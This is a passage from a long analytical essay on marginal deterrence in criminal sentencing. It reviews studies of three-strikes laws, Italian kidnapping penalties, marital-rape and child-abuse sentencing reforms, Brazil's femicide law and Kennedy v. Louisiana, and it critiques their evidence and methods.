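Most of this research concerns whether people offend at all, and a person might ignore sentences when making that decision but consider them when deciding how serious a crime to commit. Comparisons between US states are more relevant to the second decision. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* reports that in the late 1990s, states with above-median crime punished the most serious crimes less severely than other states did, and the least serious crimes more severely. By the early 2000s, both differences had reversed, and crime had fallen faster in those states, especially violent crime. This fits the theory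 of marginal deterrence, but crime also had more room to fall in states where it was unusually high, and the study's main tests concern how states set sentences rather than how sentences affect crime.

Many states have also passed "gun add-on" laws, which lengthen the sentence for a crime if the offender used a gun. These laws widen the gap between the penalties for robbery with a gun and unarmed robbery. The economist David Abrams studied around 500 of the largest US police jurisdictions from 1965 to 2002 and found that gun robberies fell after states adopted such laws, with an elasticity of about −0.1. He found no significant effect on gun assaults. Roodman repeated the robbery analysis with monthly figures, a different method of filling gaps in the records, and coverage of 80% of the population instead of 40%. Gun robberies were already in long-term decline, and in the larger data set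 he could no longer distinguish the fall after the laws from that trend.

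## Three-strikes laws and violent crime

Three-strikes laws, which 24 US states adopted or broadened between 1993 and 1995, narrow the gap between the penalties for lesser and worse crimes for people with a record, whereas gun add-on laws widen it. Most set a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, for a third conviction for a serious violent crime. These crimes typically included aggravated robbery and aggravated assault as well as rape and murder, so a robber with two earlier convictions could face about as long in prison as a killer. Studying these laws is therefore a good way to test whether flat penalties make offenders more violent.

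### How a third strike flattens the gradient

California passed its three-strikes law in 1994. A man whose daughter had been murdered by a parolee proposed it. In most other states the third crime had to be a serious violent one, but in California it could be any felony. According to *Three Strikes*, a guide from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (Brown and Jolivette 2005), one earlier conviction for a serious or violent felony (a "strike") doubled the sentence for any new felony, and two strikes raised it to at least 25 years to life. A repeat offender named Ewing received that sentence for stealing golf clubs, and the US Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 2003.

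In Brown and Jolivette's examples, someone with two strikes would typically have served two years for receiving stolen property under the old law and seven years for robbery, a difference of five years. From 1994 both crimes carried 25 years to life, so robbery no longer carried a longer sentence.

Penalties under California's three-strikes law can still rise with the seriousness and number of crimes. Under the California Penal Code's *Section 667* (2024), the minimum sentence for a third strike is 25 years or three times the ordinary sentence, whichever is longer. A crime with an ordinary sentence of eight years or less therefore carries a minimum of 25 years, while one with an ordinary sentence of 15 years carries a minimum of 45. Sentences for crimes on separate occasions also run one after the other, so two robberies on different days carry at least 50 years. Someone with two strikes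 who has robbed one shop still has a legal reason not to rob another, but much less reason not to hurt the shopkeeper during the first robbery.

Courts and prosecutors could soften this. In 1996 the state's supreme court ruled that judges may disregard earlier strikes, and surveys of district attorneys suggest that this happened in 25 to 45% of third-strike cases. If judges and prosecutors disregarded strikes more often for thieves than for robbers, expected punishment would still have risen somewhat with the seriousness of the crime. But at the end of 2004, 46% of the 7,575 third-strikers in California's prisons were serving the full sentence for a crime that was neither serious nor violent.

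Voters changed the law in 2012 by passing Proposition 36. For most felonies that are neither serious nor violent, a person with two strikes now gets double the ordinary sentence instead of 25 years to life. The exceptions include people who carried a gun during the crime and people with an earlier conviction for homicide. The change restored much of the gap in punishment between theft and robbery, but not the gap between burgling a home and robbing the person who lives there, because both count as serious. A burglar with two strikes who hears the resident on the stairs still faces 25 years to life whether he runs or attacks. The best-known studies of these laws use data from the 1990s, when California's flat sentence applied to any felony.

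### Homicide in the 24 states

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, suspected that the laws would lead a few criminals to kill victims and witnesses. In 1992 the average sentence for people entering prison for murder was 23.5 years, slightly less than the usual minimum for a third strike.

"The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws" (Marvell and Moody, 2001) compares homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. Its model controls for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, age, unemployment, income, poverty and prison population. After a state adopted a three-strikes law, it had 10–12% more homicides in the short run than the model would otherwise predict, and 23–29% more in the long run. Across the 24 states with these laws, that is about 1,400 extra deaths a year at first and 3,300 eventually.

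Homicide was falling across the country, so a state could have more homicides than predicted and still have fewer than before. In the 24 states with three-strikes laws, the number of homicides was 11.5% lower in the two years after the laws than in the two years before. In the other 26 states, it fell by 19% or 26%, depending on the years compared. The question is whether homicides in the 24 states would have fallen further without the laws.

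The long-run figures are projections. Most of the laws had been in force for only three or four years when the data ended. The model includes each state's homicide rate in the previous two years, and in its basic version about 42% of any rise carries over into the next year and 24% into the year after that. An initial rise of 10% therefore builds up to

0.10 / (1 − 0.42 − 0.24) ≈ 0.29,

or 29%. Another version lets each state follow its own trend. It has a larger initial rise and less carry-over, which gives 0.12 / (1 − 0.32 − 0.17), or about 23%. These sums assume that a rise caused by a new law carries over in the same way as any other rise in homicide.

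Very few offenders would have to change their behavior to produce effects of this size. The United States had about six homicides for every thousand other violent crimes, including unreported ones. If one of those thousand crimes had ended in a killing, there would have been seven homicides instead of six, an increase of 17%. The other 999 offenders could have no strikes, not know about the law or see no advantage in killing. The short-run estimate implies even fewer extra killings, about six in every 10,000 violent crimes.

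This looks less modest when the extra killings are attributed only to people with two strikes. If those people commit one violent crime in ten, and normally kill at the same rate as other violent offenders, six extra killings per 10,000 violent crimes amount to six per 1,000 of their crimes. The law would have to double their rate of killing almost at once. If they commit one violent crime in twenty, it would have to triple the rate.

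The best evidence that the rise in homicides had a specific cause is that other crimes hardly changed. Marvell and Moody found that total crime, excluding homicide, stayed within about 1% of what the model predicted, and other violent crime within about 2%. If worse policing or a weaker economy in the 24 states had caused the rise, robberies and assaults should have risen too. The homicide result also held up under many changes to the model.

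The short-run estimate depends more heavily on New York, which did not adopt a three-strikes law and where homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Without New York, it drops to 7 or 8%. Almost all the laws took effect within about two years of each other, so anything else that made homicide trends differ between states with and without the laws in the mid-1990s would look like an effect of the laws.

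Homicide rates had begun to diverge earlier. Between 1990 and 1993 they rose by 4.4% in the states about to adopt the laws and fell by 2% in the others. Marvell and Moody found that the gap grew by 4 or 5% a year in the three years before a law, and by 9 or 10% in the year of the law and the year after. The earlier growth could be due to chance. If it was real and continued, it would account for about half of the later jump. However, the estimate stayed at 10% when they gave each state a separate trend for the 1990s.

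Kovandzic and colleagues also found a rise in homicide when they studied US cities instead of states. Crifasi and colleagues (2016) found that three-strikes laws were associated with a 33% higher risk of fatal assaults on police officers. This fits the theory, because an officer making an arrest is an obvious target for someone who faces life in prison. But these studies rely on the same wave of laws. If something else was worsening homicide trends in the states that passed them, it would probably have affected cities and police officers there too.

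### Killings where courts rarely used the law

Marvell and Moody found more homicides than expected in 23 of the 24 states with three-strikes laws. This consistency is impressive but also suspicious, because most of those states hardly used their laws. By July 1998 California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law, or 142 for every million residents. Nevada had sentenced 112 per million, Washington 23, and Florida and Georgia eight each. Most of the others had probably sentenced almost nobody.

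These counts come from an incomplete survey, and Georgia later became a clear exception. Its law requires only one earlier conviction, and the Justice Policy Institute's *Still Striking Out* counts 5,837 people in prison under it in June 2002. Washington, whose voters approved the first of these laws in 1993, had 260.

The laws also changed sentencing rules less than their publicity suggested. All but one of the 24 states already allowed long sentences for habitual offenders, usually at the judge's discretion. Louisiana, Maryland, North Dakota and South Carolina already had three-strikes laws and only extended them to more crimes. Yet Maryland's estimated rise in homicide, about 20%, is one of the larger ones.

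Marvell and Moody reply that offenders act on what they believe about the law. A robber in a state that never uses its law may have heard about it on television and wrongly expect a life sentence. Prosecutors could also threaten a third-strike charge to get a guilty plea to another charge with a long sentence, so the law could affect sentences even where counts of its use don't show it.

People can mistakenly fear a law, as British drivers did after the drink-driving law of 1967. But the drivers' fear soon faded, and fear of a law that courts don't use should fade in the same way. Marvell and Moody instead estimate that the effect of three-strikes laws on homicide roughly doubles or triples in the long run.

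The fear should also have been strongest in California, where it was justified and the law received heavy press coverage. The estimate there is a 3% rise in one version of the model and a 3% fall in the other, the lowest overall of the 24 states. Georgia, which has the next most severe law, has the second lowest. Marvell and Moody suggest that the laws in these states prevented enough other killings, by deterring criminals or locking them up, to cancel out the extra ones. But elsewhere in the article they report almost no evidence that the laws reduced crime in either way.

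Estimates for single states are imprecise, and Marvell and Moody think most of the differences between them are probably noise. The results for California and Georgia are harder to attribute to noise, because these are two of only three states whose estimates in the basic model differ from the average by more than chance would usually produce. There is no sign that homicide rose more where the threat was greater.

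Counting all homicides also makes the theory hard to test, because the totals include domestic killings and bar fights, in which nobody is trying to silence a witness. A sharper test would be whether more robberies ended in the death of the victim or a bystander, and whether the killers had two strikes.

### Burglary before theft

*I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) studied individual offenders instead of states. The data cover about 17,000 people arrested in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco between 1990 and 1999, and include their earlier and later convictions.

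People with two strikes usually have worse records than people with one, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the law with the effect of being a more persistent criminal. Iyengar tried to avoid this by comparing people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. On Iyengar's reading of the law, only a serious or violent felony could be the first strike, but any felony after that counted as another. Somebody who committed a theft and then a burglary would therefore have one strike, while somebody who committed the burglary first would have two and would face 25 years to life for the next felony.

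Two such people might have behaved differently even without the law, since one was moving towards more serious crime and the other away from it. Iyengar therefore measured the difference between them before 1994 and attributed any later change in that difference to the law.

Among people facing a second strike, the chance of committing another crime within two years fell by 9 percentage points, or 20% as rounded in the abstract. Among those facing a third strike, it fell by 14 points, or 28%. But the share of new crimes that were violent rose by about 4 points in the second-strike group and 9 points in the third-strike group, from an overall average of 34%. Robbery rose most, while burglary fell.

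The table shows the median sentences that Iyengar reports for people facing a third strike.

| Crime | Sentence in 1990–1993 | Sentence in 1994–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.2 years | 26 years |
| Drugs | 2 years | 25 years |
| Burglary | 2 years | 22 years |
| Robbery | 4 years | 21 years |
| Assault | 6.5 years | 23 years |
| Rape | 9 years | 30 years |
| Murder | 20 years | Life |

Before the law, robbers got more than three times as long as thieves, but afterwards they got five years less. Murder still carried the heaviest sentence, and Iyengar found no rise in murders. Iyengar attributes the lack of a rise to the death penalty, which California kept for some premeditated murders. But most of the other three-strikes states also had the death penalty, so it does not explain why Marvell and Moody found larger rises in homicide there.

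Iyengar's estimates still imply that California's three-strikes law reduced violent crime overall. Each year, she estimates, the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes by stopping people from offending and added 21,000 by making the remaining offenders more violent.

The rise in the violent share is hard to interpret because it could happen even if nobody switched from burglary to robbery. As a rough calculation, take 100 people who face a third strike. Before the law, 49 of them reoffend and 34% of those commit a violent crime, which makes about 17 violent offenders. After the law, 35 reoffend and about 43% of those commit a violent crime, which makes about 15. The number of violent offenders has hardly changed, and most of the people who no longer reoffend are thieves, burglars and drug offenders.

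Iyengar concedes that this could explain the result, and reports that about three-quarters of the fall in crime came from people who would have committed non-violent crimes. As evidence of real switching, Iyengar points to a rise in rapes and assaults charged alongside burglary or theft, which might suggest that burglars had become more willing to attack people in the house. That evidence is weak because the increases are barely statistically significant even by the loosest common standard.

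The second-strike results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Doubling every sentence makes the penalty gradient steeper, because a two-year gap between burglary and robbery becomes a four-year gap. This should have strengthened marginal deterrence, yet the violent share rose in this group as well. Iyengar suggests that this is because each additional year matters less to offenders. If so, both flat penalties and long ones weaken marginal deterrence.

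Roodman found that Iyengar had misread the law, which is a more basic problem. Theft never counts as a strike, whether it comes before or after the burglary, so both people in the example have one strike and face a doubled sentence for their next felony.

The statute supports Roodman. Under Section 667, only earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies count, and a life sentence requires two or more of them. The California Supreme Court described the 1994 law the same way in *People v. Hazelton*, as did Brown and Jolivette in their official guide.

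This undermines the whole design, because once strikes are counted correctly, two people with the same serious and minor convictions have the same number of strikes whatever the order, so there is no difference in their sentences to study. Many people in Iyengar's third-strike group probably did have two real strikes, since the median sentences in the table are so long, but the method offers no suitable group to compare them with. If people convicted of burglary and then theft began to behave differently after 1994 from people convicted of theft and then burglary, the cause must be something other than the sentencing difference Iyengar describes.

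The same problem affects Iyengar's finding that the law drove criminals into other states. Among people who reoffended, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 points in the second-strike group and almost 9 in the third-strike group. Nevada and Arizona were the most common destinations. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later looked for the same movement and found no appreciable exit. Marginal Revolution's *Measuring Criminal Spillovers* (2009) reports that "everyone was leaving CA not just criminals."

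### One conviction away from life

Crime in California fell after 1994, but it also fell in states without three-strikes laws, as the California Policy Lab's *Report Provides In-Depth Look at Three-Strikes Law in California* points out. The governor credited California's three-strikes law for the state's decline. Separating the law's effect from the general decline requires comparing two groups of similar Californians who faced different sentences.

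In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared two groups of people who had been tried twice for crimes that could count as strikes. Some had two strikes, while others had only one because they were convicted of a lesser crime in one of the trials. That difference may depend on a nervous witness or a lenient judge, so Helland and Tabarrok treat it as largely luck. For any new felony, people with two strikes then faced 25 years to life, while those with one faced a doubled sentence.

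The two-strike group had 17–20% fewer felony arrests than the one-strike group. Astral Codex Ten's *Prison And Crime* reports that 40% of the two-strike group were arrested per year, compared with 48% of the one-strike group. Helland and Tabarrok found a similar difference in Texas, which had a comparable law, but none in states without one.

This effect came from a very large increase in the expected sentence, from about five years to more than 20. Roodman calculates an elasticity of only −0.12, about the same as the upper limit that Lee and McCrary found for young people in Florida.

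Roodman then reanalysed the original data and came to doubt even that, because the two groups were less alike than they had seemed. People with two strikes had an average of 7.6 earlier arrests and people with one had 8.5, a difference that an error in the published table had obscured. The gap was especially large for theft and drug crimes. Taken together, the differences between the groups were greater than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02). If the people with two strikes had been less active criminals all along, they would have had fewer arrests later even without deterrence.

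Almost all of the later difference was in arrests for drug crimes, which were 31% lower in the two-strike group. Arrests for the violent and property crimes that the FBI uses to calculate the national crime rate were practically the same in both groups. It would be odd for a life sentence to deter drug dealing but not the thefts that often pay for drugs. Roodman thinks it more likely that the people with two strikes had always been less involved with drugs.

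In *The Roodman Replication* (2017), Tabarrok praised the reanalysis and accepted that the table contained an error, but said that the paper had otherwise replicated. He did not agree with all of Roodman's conclusions, but chose not to argue the point there. Both positions are compatible with the numbers, since the overall difference in arrests is real but the law may not have caused it.

The comparison also bears on marginal deterrence, although Helland and Tabarrok did not design it to test that. Members of the one-strike group would get a longer sentence for a robbery than for a theft, while members of the two-strike group would get 25 years to life for either. If the flat penalty made people more violent, the two-strike group should have had more arrests for violence. Roodman's breakdown shows no clear difference in violent crime overall, though the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate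 rise or fall.

The one exception is murder, for which police arrested people in the two-strike group more than five times as often as people in the one-strike group. Marvell and Moody's theory predicts this, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.1). The two groups had only about 1,400 people, so a few arrests could produce a ratio that large. Assaults showed no similar rise, although robbers who had become readier to kill would presumably also injure more people who survive.

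Marvell and Moody's homicide figures are therefore the strongest evidence that three-strikes laws made offenders more violent. They do not depend on Iyengar's reading of the statute or on the two groups that Helland and Tabarrok compared. But the estimate for California is close to zero, and if the laws added 10% or more to homicides by flattening penalties, the effect should have been easiest to see there, because thousands of people were serving the sentence and any felony could trigger it.

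## Kidnapping, rape and child abuse: when the victim is the witness

Kidnapping, rape and child sexual abuse allow a closer test of marginal deterrence than three-strikes laws do, because the victim is usually the main witness. A shop robbery may leave camera footage, stolen goods and several witnesses, but a rape usually happens in private and the physical evidence is often ambiguous, so a conviction may depend entirely on the victim's testimony.

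Some offenders kill their victims to keep them from reporting the crime or testifying. *Justice at What Cost?* (Bansal and Troiano, 2025) cites an Arizona man who told an acquaintance that he and an accomplice had killed a woman to stop her testifying that they had raped her. Another man told a detective that he had killed the people he assaulted because he feared they would report him. These confessions establish the motive, but they don't show that the length of the sentence matters, since a rapist might kill to avoid five years in prison as readily as to avoid 25. Testing whether sentence length matters requires cases in which the penalty changed.

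### When killing lowers the expected punishment

Bansal and Troiano model an offender who has committed a rape and is deciding whether to kill the victim. The punishment is F_A for rape and F_B for murder. The chance of a rape conviction is p_A(1) if the victim lives and p_A(0) if the victim dies, and the chance of a murder conviction is p_B. B_B is what the offender gains from the killing apart from a lower chance of a rape conviction.

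If the victim lives, the expected punishment is p_A(1)F_A. If the offender kills, it is p_A(0)F_A + p_B F_B, less the gain B_B. Killing therefore leaves the offender no worse off if

p_A(0)F_A + p_B F_B − B_B ≤ p_A(1)F_A,

which rearranges to

F_A ≥ (p_B F_B − B_B) / (p_A(1) − p_A(0)).

The numerator is the expected punishment for the murder minus the offender's gain from it, and the denominator is how much the victim's death lowers the chance of a rape conviction. The paper prints the numerator with its sign reversed, as B_B − p_B F_B. As printed, the threshold would be negative whenever the expected punishment for murder exceeds the gain, so every rapist would kill whatever the penalty for rape. The error does not affect the main prediction that a heavier penalty for rape makes killing more attractive.

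Suppose that the sentence for murder is 40 years, that the chance of a murder conviction is 40%, and that the offender gains nothing else from killing. The expected sentence for the murder is then 16 years. The table shows how long the sentence for rape must be before killing the victim lowers the offender's total expected sentence.

| Fall in the chance of a rape conviction if the victim dies | Rape sentence at which killing starts to pay |
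|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 80 years |
| 40 percentage points | 40 years |
| 64 percentage points | 25 years |

When there is other evidence, killing the victim does little to lower a rapist's chance of conviction, and no realistic sentence for rape makes it worthwhile for him. An ordinary long sentence can be enough to make it worthwhile if the case depends on the victim alone.

### Italian kidnappers and their hostages

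A kidnapper who wants a ransom has a reason, which a rapist doesn't have, to keep the hostage alive. But once the family has paid, the hostage is mainly a witness against the kidnapper.

Italy originally punished kidnapping for ransom with 8 to 15 years in prison. Laws of 1974, 1978 and 1980 raised this in stages to between 25 and 30 years, according to Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, in *Sentenza 68/2012* (2012). The new minimum was higher than the 24-year maximum for ordinary intentional murder. A kidnapper who kills a hostage faces 30 years if he did not intend the death and life imprisonment if he did.

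*Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. It finds that hostages died more often after the penalty for kidnapping rose, which had narrowed the gap between the penalties for kidnapping and murder. The death rate fell again after Parliament increased the penalty for killing a hostage. This reversal is better evidence than the rise alone, because any other explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall.

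The result probably rests on a small number of deaths. An earlier version, *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (2013), reports the same finding for the same years but describes the kidnappings as Sardinian. A companion study by the same economists, *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (2012), counts 134 victims who survived and 28 who died in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, a death rate of 17%. If those victims were split equally into three periods, one for each state of the law, there would be about nine deaths in each. Chance alone would often move that number anywhere between seven and twelve, a death rate of 13% to 22%.

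National figures show no such pattern. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, compiles 654 kidnappings from across Italy between 1972 and 2012. The kidnappers released 440 of the hostages, 94 were freed by the police or others, 41 escaped and 79 died. Barbieri and Mete saw no marked change in the death rate over time apart from a brief spike in 1989. That counts against a large national effect from the laws of 1978 and 1980. It is weaker evidence about the 1974 law, because the data begin only two years earlier. Hostages of Sardinian gangs died at a higher rate than other hostages, and those gangs may have responded differently to the laws.

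Even if deaths did rise, the penalties may not have been the cause. The constitutional court describes the laws as a response to a surge in kidnappings by gangs that held people for very long periods and sent body parts to their families, so growing brutality may have led to the harsher penalties. Average captivity also rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, which gave hostages more time to fall ill or provoke a guard. Barbieri and Mete's count of 79 deaths includes hostages who died but were not killed by their kidnappers.

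The later fall in deaths has rival explanations too. Parliament reduced sentences for kidnappers who broke with their accomplices and helped to free the hostage. This lowered the penalty for release relative to that for murder, so it would be a case of marginal deterrence even if the heavier penalty for murder had no effect. In 1991 Parliament also made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a victim's family. Detotto and colleagues found that kidnappings in Sardinia were shorter after that law, presumably because there was less money to wait for.

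It is equally hard to tell whether the long sentences reduced kidnapping. Government lawyers told the constitutional court that the sentences had quickly reduced it. But kidnappers seized 511 people between 1974 and 1984, even though the first increase in the penalty came at the start of that period. The number fell to 102 in the following ten years. Other explanations for the decline include the growth of the cocaine trade, which was safer and paid better than kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete also cite the political pressure on governments to protect hostages.

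In the case that reached the court in 2012, three people had held a man for just over four hours to recover money lost in a drug deal. They faced at least 25 years, the same minimum as if they had held him for two years. The court ruled that judges must be able to reduce the sentence by up to a third in minor cases. Without such a reduction, a very high minimum also gives kidnappers little legal reason to let a hostage go early, unless they qualify for the discount for helping to free him.

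United States federal kidnapping law once gave kidnappers a reason not to kill their victims. A jury could recommend death only if the victim had not been "liberated unharmed", according to a ruling by the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1971). Kidnappers could therefore avoid the death penalty by releasing the victim unharmed. Those who had already injured the victim had lost that protection, so the law gave them much less reason not to kill.

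### Wives as witnesses

Until the 1970s, American husbands could not be prosecuted for raping their wives. Nebraska ended this marital exemption in 1976, and other states followed over several decades. Bansal and Troiano compare the change in homicides in each state that ended the exemption with the change over the same years in states that had not yet done so. Between 2005 and 2008, 21 states adopted laws that set a minimum of 25 years in prison for sexually abusing a young child, and Bansal and Troiano use a similar method to study them.

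| | End of the marital exemption | 25-year minimum for child sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Victims counted | People killed by a husband or wife | Children under 12 |
| Average killings per state per year | 19.3 | 13.6 |
| Estimated rise after the law | 27% | 80% |
| Range consistent with the data (95%) | 3% to 55% | 22% to 165% |
| Extra killings at that average | about 5 | about 11 |

Bansal and Troiano describe the five extra victims as wives, but the FBI homicide figures they use for this estimate include husbands killed by wives. Separating the two would be a simple way to test whether men were killing their wives to escape rape charges. If they were, only deaths of wives should have risen.

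The theory is also weakest when the rapist is the victim's husband. When a woman dies violently, her husband is usually an obvious suspect, whereas marital rape is hard to prove even if she testifies. Suppose a husband who kills his wife has an 80% chance of being convicted and sentenced to 40 years. His chance of conviction for raping her is 5%, falling to zero if she is dead. By the formula above, killing her would lower his expected sentence only if the sentence for rape were more than 640 years. These figures are invented, but more moderate ones still give a threshold far above any real sentence. A husband who panics or badly misjudges the odds might kill anyway, but the length of the sentence would then have little effect on his choice.

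Killings by other partners create a further difficulty. Bansal and Troiano estimate that killings by all current and former partners, including boyfriends and girlfriends, rose by 36%. On an average of 36.2 a year, that is about 13 extra deaths, of which only five involve married couples. The other eight would be a rise of nearly half among people who were not married to their killers. A few of these victims may have been former wives who could have testified about the marriage, but the exemption as Bansal and Troiano describe it had never covered boyfriends, so the law should not have had its largest effect on killings outside marriage.

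Bansal and Troiano also checked killings that the reform should not have affected. They report no detectable effect on killings of strangers or siblings. The estimate for siblings is slightly negative, but the estimate for strangers is a 16% rise, compared with 21% for spouses under the same method. Murders by anyone other than a partner rose by an estimated 10%. None of these comparison estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too imprecise to show that spousal killings rose by more than other killings did. Up to half of the apparent effect may be a general rise in murder in the reforming states.

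Other changes in family life and policing could account for the rest. Many states began requiring the police to make arrests for domestic violence during the same decades. The end of the exemption may also have encouraged women to report or leave their husbands, and some men kill in revenge for that. The reform would then have contributed to those deaths, but a lighter sentence for rape might not have prevented them, because the killer would be punishing a woman who had already spoken to the police or left.

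### Twenty-five years for child abuse

The laws on child sexual abuse began in Florida in 2005, after a man with earlier convictions for sex offences kidnapped, raped and murdered nine-year-old Jessica Lunsford. They are a better test than the marital exemption because they raised the penalty for an already serious crime. A young child may also be the only person who can identify the abuser.

But an 80% rise is far too large for the proposed cause to explain. Bansal and Troiano count all homicides of children under 12, and many of these are killings of babies and toddlers by parents or carers who had not sexually abused them. If one killing in twenty had been committed to conceal sexual abuse, that would be about 0.7 a year in an average state. For the law to add 11 a year, such killings would have to become 17 times as common. Even if the share had been one in five, they would have to become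 five times as common.

The figure of 11 is too high for most states. A few large states raise the average to 13.6, and Bansal and Troiano's method measures proportional changes in each state, which gives a single extra death much more weight in a small state. Their summary figures imply that a more typical state had about six killings a year. For that state, the same estimate means about five extra deaths, nearly doubling the number of killings.

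Changes in how killings were recorded may explain part of the rise. The data come from a national system that police forces join voluntarily, and a state's total includes only the homicides reported by forces that have joined. If more forces joined in the states that passed the laws, recorded killings would rise there even if no more children were killed. Police and coroners may also have looked harder at suspicious deaths after a child's murder caused outrage. The analysis covers 32 states, 17 of which passed a law, and does not include Florida.

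The laws gave nobody a new reason to kill people over 40, so a rise in recorded killings of that group should point to a change in record-keeping. Bansal and Troiano find no statistically significant change, but their three estimates are rises of 8%, 21% and 32%. Each margin of error is wide enough to include a rise as large as the one for children, so the comparison can't rule out a general increase in recorded homicide.

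They also compare states with and without the death penalty. They expect a heavier penalty for abuse to cause more killings in states without it, because murder there carries less extra punishment. The estimates are consistent with this. Child killings rose by 26% in states with the death penalty, which could easily be chance, and by 185% in states without it, according to the paper's table (the text gives 219%). The difference between the two groups is suggestive but could also be chance (p is roughly 0.1). A near-tripling of all child homicides also makes the problem of scale worse.

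This prediction also doesn't follow from the model alone. In the formula, a heavier punishment for murder raises the threshold at which an offender benefits from killing. A longer sentence for abuse pushes more offenders past that threshold, but how many more depends on how many were already close to it, and either group of states could have more of them.

### Raising the penalty for the killing

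These reforms all raised the penalty for the lesser crime. If marginal deterrence works, a legislature should also be able to protect victims by raising the penalty for killing them.

American states differ widely in how steeply sentences rise with the seriousness of the crime. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, this gradient was 23 times as steep in Oregon, the steepest state, as in Minnesota, the flattest. Among the inmates studied, the average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as for attempted trespassing. For the same type of crime, sentences were 19% longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years for the average inmate. They were also longer where police pay was lower, which the study uses as a sign that catching criminals was cheaper. Both patterns were stronger for more serious crimes, as Mookherjee and Png's model predicts.

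This is evidence that legislatures and courts behave as if marginal deterrence mattered, but they would also punish murder much more severely than trespass if they cared only about what offenders deserve. Researchers could test marginal deterrence more directly by comparing states to see whether a smaller share of rapes and kidnappings end in death where the gap between the penalties is wider.

In 2015, a new Brazilian law classified femicide as a heinous crime and raised the expected penalty for it. The law defines femicide as killing a woman because of her gender, including killings that involve domestic violence or contempt for women. Costa, Masi and colleagues (2026), in *Sentencing severity, victim behaviour, and the prevention of domestic violence*, followed women in the state of Rio Grande do Sul through ten years of official records. They compared women from places where more men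 already had a history of violence against women with those from places where fewer did.

Domestic violence fell after the reform, mostly through a drop in serious offences short of killing, such as injuries and threats. The simplest version of marginal deterrence does not predict this. If the law had only persuaded men to stop short of killing, some killings would have become injuries, and injuries would have risen slightly or stayed the same. Men may instead have avoided beatings that could end in a death. Women also asked for protection orders more often and earlier in the abuse, which probably explains part of the fall.

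Recorded femicides across Brazil nevertheless rose from 527 in 2015 to 1,510 in 2024, according to the science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. This rise does not show that the law failed, because the category was new in 2015 and police and prosecutors needed time to start using it for deaths they would previously have recorded as ordinary homicides. A count of all women killed at home would be a better measure.

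### Death for child rape

In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could execute someone for raping a child who survived. A Louisiana jury had convicted Patrick Kennedy of raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter and sentenced him to death under a state law that allowed that sentence if the victim was under 12.

The National Association of Social Workers and several groups that campaign against sexual violence sided with Kennedy. Their brief, quoted in an Oxford University Press case summary, used the term "marginal deterrence" and pointed out that abusers would "face no greater penalty for raping and killing their victims" than for rape alone. They also argued that families would be less willing to report a relative who might be executed. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions* adds a third objection, that capital cases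 would force children to relive the abuse through repeated trials and appeals.

The court struck down the law by five votes to four, holding that the death penalty is unconstitutional for crimes against individuals in which the victim does not die. The decision rested mainly on a national consensus against such executions and on proportionality, but Courthouse News reports that the majority also thought the penalty might remove a rapist's incentive not to kill. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, did not try to rebut this prediction. He replied that policy arguments have no bearing on whether a punishment is cruel and unusual, and that the constitution does not allow judges to strike down a law because it might be bad for victims.

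Bansal and Troiano's formula adds the punishments for rape and murder, which makes sense for prison terms served one after the other but not for the death penalty, since a state can execute someone only once. If both crimes carry death, the abuser is in the same position as the robber who faced 40 years either way, and killing the victim helps the abuser only if it lowers the overall chance of conviction for either crime.

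Whether killing the child helps an abuser escape punishment depends on who the abuser is. A stranger may gain a great deal if nobody else can connect him to the child. A stepfather like Kennedy would probably gain less, because he would be among the first people the police questioned and a child's death is much harder to overlook than abuse.

The social workers' two main arguments also partly conflict. If relatives stay silent because they fear an execution, a living child is less likely to bring about a conviction, and the abuser has less reason to kill. A law that strongly discourages reporting might therefore cause fewer killings than the incentive argument suggests. This doesn't justify the law, because the same silence makes abusing children less risky for the abuser.

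Several states have since passed laws that challenge the ruling. In 2023, Florida allowed the death penalty for raping a child under 12, and its legislature wrote into the statute that the Supreme Court had decided *Kennedy* wrongly. Tennessee followed in 2024, and Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma in 2025. Abusers in these states who know about the ruling have good reason to doubt that they would ever be executed for rape. So if child homicides do not rise there, that will be weak evidence that equal penalties for rape and murder are safe.

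## Prisoners who already have the maximum sentence

If the threat of more time in prison is what restrains prisoners, those serving life without parole should be the most dangerous, because their sentences can't be extended. This fear about life without parole spread as more American states adopted it. Sorensen and Reidy (2019), in *Nothing to Lose?*, quote a 1982 warning about a "new breed of super-inmates prone to violence and uncontrollable behavior." By 2016 the United States had 53,290 people serving life without parole, more than four times as many as in 1992, and prisons generally housed them alongside other inmates.

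Where a state keeps the death penalty, life prisoners still have something to lose by killing. Florida can execute a life prisoner who murders a guard, but it can add nothing that matters to the sentence of one who beats a guard without killing him. Assault records are therefore a better test of the prediction than murder records.

In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commuted the state's death sentences to life without parole. The change affects 548 people if a state court approves, according to Castellano (2026) in *Gavin Newsom Issues Commutations for All 548 Californians Facing Execution*. In theory it restores some marginal deterrence, because a court could sentence these prisoners to death again for a new murder. But that threat is weak because Newsom had suspended executions nearly eight years earlier, as Faheid and Sayers (2026) report in *Newsom commutes sentences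 of all California death row prisoners*.

### Life without parole and other long sentences

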